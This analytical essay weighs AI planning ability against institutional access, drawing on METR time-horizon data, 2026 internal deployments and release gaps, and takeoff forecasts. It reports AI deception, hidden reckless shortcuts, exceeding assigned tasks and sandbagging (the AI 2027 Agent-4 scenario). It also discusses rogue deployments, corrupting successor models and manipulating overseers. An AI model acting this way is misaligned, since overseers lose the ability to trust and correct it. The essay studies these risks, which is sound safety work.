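Data from inside the laboratories suggest weaker performance than the time horizon does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that its agents still perform unevenly. When researchers delegated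 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them. A model with a 40-hour time horizon, on a curve as steep as the one in the worked example, should finish about 79% of three-hour tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) nevertheless treats the 46% result as a sign that AI development could speed up.

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Benchmark designers need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so they favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, an extrapolation of METR's chart gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and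 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

The 26.7 hours is an estimate converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, and not a METR measurement. It looks too high, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of one working week would have an 80% horizon of about four hours, which is 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes rather than 133 times.

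Naam has also responded to critics, who object to the use of the index and suggest that some of the delegated tasks were impossible. METR removes or repairs tasks that turn out to be confusing or wrongly scored, but a busy researcher may well ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist. Impossible tasks distort the 80% horizon most. If a quarter of the delegated tasks were impossible, no model could succeed at 80% of them, and OpenAI's 46% would mean success on 61% of the possible tasks.

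Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies whose data Naam uses. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), published two weeks before Naam's critique, describes METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra estimates that this would require AI to make researchers' labour about ten times as productive, and Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve. Gains that large are hard to reconcile with agents that are reliable only on 12-minute tasks. However, most of the evidence that METR found most informative is redacted in the public version, and we can't infer from faster research how long a task Anthropic's agents can finish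 alone.

Agents' lack of inside knowledge may explain part of the gap between METR's results and OpenAI's. METR gives its human testers and the models the same written instructions. A task from an OpenAI researcher may depend on knowing OpenAI's code, last week's failed experiment and what a particular colleague will accept as finished. An agent without that knowledge can fail the task even if it could have planned the work. METR's number is therefore closer to a measure of planning ability alone, while OpenAI's also reflects the missing knowledge. If this is right, agents with deeper access would do better at real work without getting better at planning.

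### How far to trust the curve

Time horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. METR says the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty. The suite had about 230 tasks to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, and a different selection could often have halved or doubled the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them.

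The human times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five. It estimated the rest, and about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Such errors probably make the longest tasks seem longer than they are, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

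A model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. Without careless failures on easy tasks in the data, the fitted curve can drop more steeply and cross 50% sooner. Both horizons depend on the same two fitted numbers, so improvement on hard tasks can also lower the 80% horizon, as METR (2026) shows in a January note on the metric's limits.

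The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for error in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR tended to assign stronger engineers to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. It is less clear how long that growth will continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four reasonable models fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

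Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The relationship between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again above 30 hours, where the January suite had no tasks, so a rise from one week to ten weeks might be a small improvement or an enormous one.

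They also found that repeated attempts at the same task usually all pass or all fail. This happened in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. A 50% success rate therefore means something closer to succeeding reliably on half the tasks and failing reliably on the rest. Retrying a failed step would help a planner less than the 50% figure suggests, but a planner that could predict which steps it would complete could build a far more dependable plan.

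### Which parts of dangerous planning have numbers

The best measurements of planning ability come from long technical tasks with clear instructions and a clear test of success. Public models can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, though that estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The evidence on judgment is thin and comes from tasks that have little to do with running or deceiving an institution.

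How well models predict particular people's responses still has to be inferred, because software tasks involve nobody who can stall, refuse or grow suspicious. Models have been trained on vast amounts of writing about how people behave, which is a reason to expect them to predict people fairly well. The judgment results are a reason to expect less, although scoring philosophical arguments is very different from predicting what a deputy will approve. Human working time may not be a useful scale for such skills. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Kwa and Cheng, who found that it predicted AI success poorly for video understanding, and by Mertens and colleagues, who found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

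Planning ability does not become dangerous at any particular task length. Gaining power over an institution might take a group of people years, but an AI planner could divide that work into thousands of tasks that each take a day or two and give them to copies of itself. This helps only if the planner can tell whether each task succeeded.

A planner that attacks software can often tell quickly whether an attack worked, because it either gains access to the machine or doesn't. It would rely mostly on the skills that METR has measured best and that are improving fastest. A planner that needs the controller's approval would rely much more on judgment and on predicting people. There is less evidence about those skills, and today's models are probably weaker at them.

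## Why the strongest models work inside laboratories first

The estimate of a working week applies to publicly available models. Developers already use newer ones internally, and the first AI capable of dangerous planning will probably spend some weeks in internal use before any bank or ministry can give it access to its systems. The hopeful argument depends on institutions still limiting AI's access when its planning becomes dangerous. The AI's developer is an exception, because it gives each new model access to its own systems first.

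### From training to general release

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, often before anyone outside has it. The release gap is the time between a model's first internal use and its general availability, when any customer can use it. Developers typically use a new model internally for weeks or months before any public release, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

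Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skill, internally. Developers save versions of a model throughout training, and staff can start using an early version while training continues. Anthropic had let staff use previous models as soon as a version looked ready in tests run during training. Mythos Preview was improving so much that the company added a 24-hour review. During the review, only a small group could use the model, while alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. One set replayed a week of real requests from the company's own coding agents. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic opened the model to its staff on 24 February.

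The review missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use in which the model took reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and, on rare occasions, hid them. Nearly all involved early versions, and Anthropic is fairly confident that none served a hidden goal. A day of testing wasn't enough to catch the behaviour because it was rare and appeared in long working sessions, which automated tests imitate badly. A small test group also couldn't give the model as wide a variety of tasks as a whole company does.

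Ordinary work was therefore the real test, and few people outside Anthropic knew the results until the company published them on 7 April. By then, Anthropic had already changed its training in response. A failure inside a laboratory can lead the developer to improve its methods without changing what anyone else believes about the risk, so it is a poor warning shot unless the developer reports it.

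In its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. OpenAI now runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. Outside testers usually start later and have little time. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

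### What the model does for its developer

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that by April the company was using Mythos Preview in research, model training, security and product safeguards, sometimes with little human involvement. The model could do many kinds of tasks that take a specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. It had no permission to manage access controls, so it couldn't officially widen its own access.

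Developers have a commercial reason to keep their strongest models in-house longer. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors. The essay mentions an employee-only coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data. Training a model on a company's data goes further than connecting it to an account. Google's new terms forbid outside tools from training on Workspace mail, but no such contract stops a developer from training every copy of a model on its own records.

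### Release gaps in 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partner organisations on 7 April, 42 days after its own staff began using it. The partners maintain important software and were allowed to use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to a company notice reproduced by Willison (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of one new model, and Fable 5 was the one for general use. A model of this class thus became generally available 105 days after Anthropic's staff began using the first one, Mythos Preview.

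Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that immediately barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 26 June, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The controls ended on 30 June, and general access returned the next day.

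The Trump administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the government's first such request to an American company before a launch. The limited preview began on 26 June, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and Notebookcheck (2026) dates general availability to 9 July. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension of 12 June, so the release gap was probably at least 27 days.

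OpenAI gave selected organisations access to GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and promised it to paying customers within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had planned to launch its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

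| Model | First internal use | First outside release | General availability | Release gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | Withheld | 42 days to restricted release; never closed |
| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | 9 June | 9 June, suspended from 12 June to 1 July | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 | Probably before 12 June | 26 June | 9 July | Probably 27 days or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | 3 September | Promised within days | Unknown |
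| GPT-6.1 Astra | By September, in tests | None | Cancelled, 28 September | Never closed |

Only Mythos Preview has a start date from its developer, so these cases don't establish a typical gap, but they allow a rough estimate of how far ahead an internal model might be. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a developer with a 42-day lead has a model whose horizon is about 30% longer than that of its customers' model. With a 105-day lead, the horizon is nearly twice as long. The lead may sometimes be larger, because progress isn't smooth. With Mythos Preview included, Anthropic's index of benchmark results was rising between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where its analysts split the data.

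The best planner can also end up inside a laboratory when the company cancels its release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, since cancelling a release doesn't by itself end internal use. Gangwar reports that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help, so it was probably a stronger planner than the model OpenAI sold.

Government limits on release can also leave internal use mostly intact. Even some Anthropic employees lost access under the June export controls, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. But the order applied to foreign nationals, so American staff could presumably keep using the models.

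### One familiar institution

During the release gap, a planner could use its developer's code, training plans and experimental results, as well as staff discussions if someone has connected it to the company's chat system. It could learn which training runs nobody checks at weekends, or which researcher approves changes after a quick look. A model inside a large laboratory also already works among thousands of processors, while the AI in the budget story had to get $36,000 past a deputy to rent any.

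A model's knowledge of most institutions outside its laboratory would come from public text. Anthropic's web crawler doesn't collect pages that require a password or sign-in, though the company also trains on some private datasets. A model trained mainly on public text may know a ministry's procurement rules in detail but not which official lets invoices sit for a month. It can explain how banks screen payments, but only a bank's own files record which transfers prompt its fraud team to make a call. Public material on power grids is mostly about engineering, and what a control room does by hand during a storm may be known only to its operators.

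One test hints at this unevenness. Outside testers had an early version of Mythos Preview attack simulated computer networks. It completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed against a network that imitated operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. It may have failed because such systems are harder to attack, not because it lacked knowledge, and it might have succeeded with more computation.

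A developer's mail also includes its correspondence with outsiders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, and two White House offices made the request to limit its release, according to Axios. An agent that could read OpenAI's correspondence might learn a lot about how those officials make decisions about AI models, but nothing about how the Treasury pays its suppliers.

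Restricted releases affect which institutions the planner learns about next. Software firms and banks adopt ordinary assistants early, but the first outsiders to use Mythos Preview were organisations that maintain widely used software, which gave it access to find security flaws. A model doing that work learns about programs that many other institutions depend on, but little about who approves those institutions' budgets.

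Even a model with deep access at its developer may not understand everything it can read. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, and only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Respondents said its weaknesses included understanding the organisation's priorities and managing ambiguous, week-long tasks. In one session, an employee asked the model for a tutorial on adapting code to a different kind of chip. The model had read the source code but hadn't checked which solution the company's production models used, and the tutorial's central argument was irrelevant.

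In another session, the model gave two confident but contradictory accounts of how Anthropic's API handles messages, basing the second on outdated documentation recalled from training. The employee then asked it to run a test. A single API call at the start would have settled the question, and a more capable planner would probably check sooner. These lapses look more like poor judgment than a lack of access, and they may disappear as models improve.

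### METR's look inside four companies

Some models already have deep access to the companies that develop them, and their limits indicate how much a model can do with such access if it can't plan dangerously. METR studied these models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could keep non-public facts out of the public report, but they had no right to approve it.

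METR assessed whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without anyone at the company knowing or approving. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

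The evidence on motive is mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

The findings on means match the pattern in the time horizon data. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and modelling adversaries. They worked inside the institutions where AI has some of its deepest access, so a lack of inside knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole weakness. Planning ability was probably a tighter limit than access at these four companies in early 2026, though METR did not test that comparison directly. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase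 substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR acknowledges that its independence was limited. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice until it approved its information for publication. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report therefore describes the group better than it describes any one company, and a particularly bad result at one company might never have appeared.

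### Is knowing the developer enough?

A pessimist can accept all this and still doubt that a planner's ignorance of banks and ministries offers much protection. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test in July, Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. Unlike every other institution, the developer builds the next model and deploys it to the rest. A planner that knew its developer well could try to shape its successors, which would later take over customers' accounts through in-place upgrades. If that works, only the planner's ignorance of its developer matters, and internal deployment removes that ignorance.

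Anthropic takes part of this argument seriously. It examined six ways Mythos Preview could raise the risk of later disasters. Two would affect future models directly, through hidden flaws in code and corrupted training data, and two would weaken safety research. Anthropic judged the overall risk very low but higher than for its earlier models.

Models already help make other models, so the opportunity exists. Mythos Preview's training data included text that other models had generated, and Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and rated hundreds of thousands of transcripts from its training for Anthropic's researchers. According to Axios, GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

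The weakest step is the transfer of goals, because a planner could know every file in a laboratory and still not know how to give a successor a particular goal. When Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which are much weaker than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic has limited confidence that the result carries over. A stronger planner might find a method that its developer lacks. It might also try only to keep safety research from improving, which requires no transfer of goals.

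A planner that knows only its developer would have to start there, at an institution that watches its agents unusually closely. OpenAI, for example, monitors complete records of what GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning.

A successor also might not reach everyone. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers because of its own tests, and a government order made Fable 5 unavailable to customers for 19 days. A plan that relies on general release therefore depends on predicting what the Commerce Department will do, and the developer's files contain only fragments about the department. The successor would reach only institutions that choose that developer's products, so every generation of models would remain unfamiliar with a defence ministry that keeps AI agents out.

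A simpler version of the objection avoids most of these difficulties. The planner could behave well throughout the release gap, pass its tests and go out to customers itself, with its goals unchanged. The tests might catch the planner, and its copies at different institutions would still need a way to pool what they learn. But if release gaps are as short as the 2026 cases suggest, the planner may have to rely on its knowledge of one institution for only a few weeks or months.

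## Which comes first: the forecasts and a worked calculation

When an AI that can plan dangerously leaves its lab, what it can read depends on how many institutions have given AI access by then. Forecasters disagree about that number, mostly because they disagree about what happens to the economy and to governments before AI becomes extremely capable. Some expect AI to be at work almost everywhere by that point. Others expect the decisive model to appear while most institutions are still running pilots. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide evidence for and against both views, and a short calculation shows how easily the order of broad access and dangerous planning can change.

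### Would weaker AI transform the economy first?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 for a gradual takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to far more capable than people. He reasoned that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of a technology before the impressive one. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly capable one would already be enormously valuable, so companies and armies would use it. As a test of gradual takeoff, he proposed that world output should double over some four-year period, which takes growth of about 19% a year, before it doubles over any one-year period.

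Growth like that would require firms to go beyond chatbots and let AI into their purchasing, hiring and accounts. On this view, broad access comes well before any model can plan well enough to overcome human resistance. The first model that could do so would be well informed, but the people it faced would have lived through years of upheaval and might be wary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky went through this argument passage by passage in a debate transcribed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He grants that a precursor always exists but denies that it has a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical there was an almost critical one, and the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly just as well at an 80% lower speed. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10%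 of our effect on the world. Christiano replies that AI developers, unlike evolution, are selecting for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more smoothly this time. Yudkowsky thinks this misses the point of the chimpanzee example, which is that a small change in design can enormously widen a mind's abilities.

Yudkowsky also argues that regulation and bureaucracy hold weaker AI back. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when approval takes most of the time. He therefore expected the world economy to stay on its trend until an AI could get around such obstacles, and humanity to die very soon afterwards. He also didn't expect a series of partial successes that people could learn from, because an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait until it could hide everything. On this view, AI can plan dangerously before it gains broad access to institutions,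 but its ignorance of institutions protects nobody because it doesn't need their consent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he later wrote with Nate Soares, predicts the outcome with much more confidence than the date or the path.

So far neither picture fits well. Commercial use has grown faster than Yudkowsky's remarks about bureaucracy would suggest. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion when AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) appeared. Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). But world economic growth is far below 19%, and nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on productivity from AI.

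Christiano has become much more alarmed. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. If a takeover came that soon, the 2018 test would fail, because a four-year doubling that finished before late 2027 would have had to begin in 2023, and none did. He never treated a slow takeoff as certain, though, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts his probability of a fast one at about one in three.

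A weaker form of his claim has held up, because AI is already in wide, though often shallow, use and no known model could overpower human resistance. The knowledge gap depends only on this weaker form, since an agent can read a year of a company's mail even if the company's output hasn't risen. Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to score, because almost any quiet year could precede an abrupt end.

### Fast laboratories and slow institutions

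In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, an imaginary company named OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house because they speed up its research and seem too dangerous to release. By March 2027, 200,000 copies of one model are writing the company's code. In July, OpenBrain sells the public a cheaper and weaker version. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned.

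People then get a warning when testers find that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Somebody leaks the safety team's memo, and the public is furious. A committee of company and government representatives still votes six to four to keep using the model, partly because a Chinese rival is two months behind. The hopeful argument depends on people catching a dangerous planner before institutions give it broad access. Here people catch it at about the right time, but their response fails.

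In the darker of the scenario's two endings, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 has access to OpenBrain's Slack messages and email. It can predict which evidence would make the committee stop it and which would win it more freedom, so it produces only the second kind. By December, cabinet officials and military leaders are consulting it directly, and within a few months it knows everything important in OpenBrain and the US government. The public gets access only in 2028. In this ending, the model is capable before it has broad access, and it gains that access because it is so useful. OpenBrain's own records give it enough information to persuade the committee, and officials then supply the rest of what it needs to know.

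The group has checked the scenario against events three times this year. In February, progress on its 2025 predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, the estimate was 70% to 90%. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. The November figure covers one measure, while the earlier ones average several, so the three don't form a trend.

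It also depends on METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. The Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the details. In an 11-week investigation, METR found that an index of benchmark scores had gone from rising about 15 points a year to about 29. It estimates the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR labels the claim that AI causes roughly 80% of the current extra speed a guess. Most of the tests have clear goals and checkable answers, so the index is better evidence of technical skill than of skill at handling people.

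Lifland and colleagues still changed their forecasts a great deal. Unless developers deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The scenario's assumption of secrecy has proved less accurate than its predicted pace. It put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, but in February the group estimated that the top American companies were really zero to two months apart. Companies in such a close race have a strong reason to sell the models they have, and the release gaps in 2026 were mostly weeks or a few months. By the time a real model had Agent-5's abilities, AI agents would therefore probably already be connected at many more institutions than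 the scenario assumes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject most of this picture in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because institutions are slow to hand over decisions that matter. One scenario in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank CFG, depends on the same kind of delay. In it, simple uses such as translation spread easily, but uses inside complex business processes take years because they need customisation, security reviews and staff training.

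Surveys of AI researchers show how large such a delay might be. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate what AI can do from what people use it for. In the 2023 survey they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. The median for full automation was also 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, so the respondents' estimates were probably not very firm.

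If institutions are this slow and the laboratories keep their pace, AI will be capable of dangerous planning long before it gains broad access. But slow delegation preserves the knowledge gap only where it also keeps AI from reading internal material. A bank can refuse for twenty years to let AI approve a loan and still connect an assistant to the loan officers' mail this winter. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about decisions and productivity while the assistant learns how the loan officers decide. Agents such as OpenAI's dots reached companies within weeks, and none of those companies had to hand over a decision first.

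On the capability side, Sarma and colleagues say people should revise long timelines if AI finishes multiweek software projects on its own. AI has already done this for some projects. Cotra mentions a C compiler and the port of a large game, either of which would take a person weeks or months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes the same point in its title, but limits it to software work that is easy to check.

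### A race between two curves

A small calculation shows what these disagreements do to the order. Every input in it is illustrative:

- Planning ability starts at a time horizon of 40 hours and becomes dangerous at 1,000 hours, which is about half a working year.
- AI starts with access to 10% of important institutions, and access counts as broad at 50%. An institution is important if a plan to gain power would have to pass through it.
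- The time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and the odds of access double every 9 months.

The odds are the share of institutions that admit AI divided by the share that don't, so 10% access means odds of 1 to 9. Doubling the odds repeatedly takes access from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and 64%. This gives an S-curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens as the last reluctant institutions join. With *t* in months, *h* for the horizon in hours and *a* for the access share, the two curves are

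*h* = 40 × 2^(*t*/3.6)

*a*/(1 − *a*) = (1/9) × 2^(*t*/9)

The horizon has to grow 25-fold, which takes 4.64 doublings, or about 17 months. The odds of access have to grow ninefold, which takes 3.17 doublings, or about 28 months, so planning ability comes first by almost a year.

If the horizon instead doubles every 7 months and the odds of access double every 6, dangerous planning takes about 32 months and broad access only 19, so the order reverses and access comes first. With these thresholds, planning comes first whenever the doubling time for the odds of access is more than about one and a half times the doubling time for the horizon.

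Both doubling times for the horizon are defensible. Doubling every 3.6 months matches the tenfold yearly growth in *METR Time Horizons*, which also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Doubling every 7 months is METR's older trend. Two forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) chose 4 and 4.5 months. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will stall before 2030 for lack of data or energy, and equally plausible that it will accelerate dramatically.

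The access rate is much less certain. In the US Census survey, the odds that a business used AI were doubling about every 17 months between November 2025 and October 2026. At that rate, access would take more than four years to go from 10% to 50%, and planning would come first even on the slower horizon trend. But Meta's agent Muse reached more than a third of companies in six weeks. Neither figure measures how many important institutions let AI read the records a planner would need.

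### Trading skill against knowledge

Describing the danger with two separate thresholds is crude, because knowledge can partly make up for a lack of skill, as in the budget story. Suppose instead that danger begins when the time horizon multiplied by the access share reaches 500 hours, another illustrative figure. A planner with access to all the important institutions would need a horizon of 500 hours, one with access to half would need 1,000, and one with access to a tenth would need 5,000.

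With doubling times of 3.6 and 9 months, danger now begins at about month 19. By then the horizon is about 1,540 hours and access is nearly a third. So the planner would be familiar with some of the institutions in its way, but not most.

The table gives the results in months for all four combinations of the illustrative rates.

| Horizon doubles every | Access odds double every | 1,000-hour horizon | 50% access | Horizon × access = 500 hours | The same, with access frozen at 10% |
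|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 9 months | 16.7 | 28.5 | 19.0 (access 32%) | 25.1 |
| 3.6 months | 6 months | 16.7 | 19.0 | 17.3 (access 45%) | 25.1 |
| 7 months | 9 months | 32.5 | 28.5 | 31.4 (access 56%) | 48.8 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 32.5 | 19.0 | 28.4 (access 75%) | 48.8 |

Slower AI progress postpones the danger, but it also produces a better-informed planner, because institutions have had longer to connect their systems.

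The last column shows what would happen if institutions stopped admitting AI today. On the fast horizon trend and the slower access trend, freezing access at 10% delays the danger from month 19 to month 25. If horizons double every 7 months, the same freeze delays it from month 31 to month 49. Without the freeze, access would have grown to 3.2 times its starting level by month 19. The horizon has to make up that factor, which takes 1.7 doublings, or only six months at the fast rate. With the freeze, the first dangerous planner would also have a horizon of 5,000 hours and have information about far fewer institutions.

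The delay from a freeze depends heavily on the assumption that skill and knowledge multiply. Suppose knowledge matters less, so that the horizon is multiplied by the *square root* of the access share, with the threshold still at 500. On the same trends, danger then begins around month 16, and the freeze delays it only to month 19. Plans like ROME's cryptocurrency mining, which needed nobody's approval, would fit this version better. Multiplying also gives the wrong result when access is near zero. It implies that a planner with no access is harmless however skilled it is, but that planner still has public text and could break into a mail server.

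### What the calculation leaves out

The access share counts each institution as either open or closed, so it ignores how much access an AI has. A ministry would count as open whether an assistant can read its press releases or its payment approvals. If most early access is shallow, the true starting figure is well below 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the first dangerous planner gets all the access that AI has anywhere. This is partly true, because when a developer upgrades a model in place, the new version keeps the old one's access. But a new Anthropic model wouldn't gain OpenAI's customers. If three developers each held a third of the access, the planner would have only a third of *a*. The danger would then begin at about month 23 or 24 instead of 19, assuming the fast horizon trend and the slower access trend.

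The 40-hour starting point describes public models. An unreleased model with a 105-day lead over them, like Mythos Preview's, could reach 1,000 hours about three months before a public model does. It would have deep access to its developer and hardly any to other institutions, so a single access share can't describe both.

The curves also affect each other. More capable AI is more useful, so institutions have more reason to admit it, and it can do much of the work of connecting itself to old software. AI 2027 describes an extreme case, in which Agent-5 wins access to the government in weeks. If access speeds up whenever planning improves, the gap of almost a year between the two thresholds could shrink to very little. A frightening incident could instead make institutions disconnect agents they had already admitted.

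AI can also accelerate its own planning ability. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, because the skills a model uses to complete a multiweek task should also work for a multimonth one. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours at about month 14 instead of 17. It would also become infinite at month 36, a sign that the formula is no longer realistic by then.

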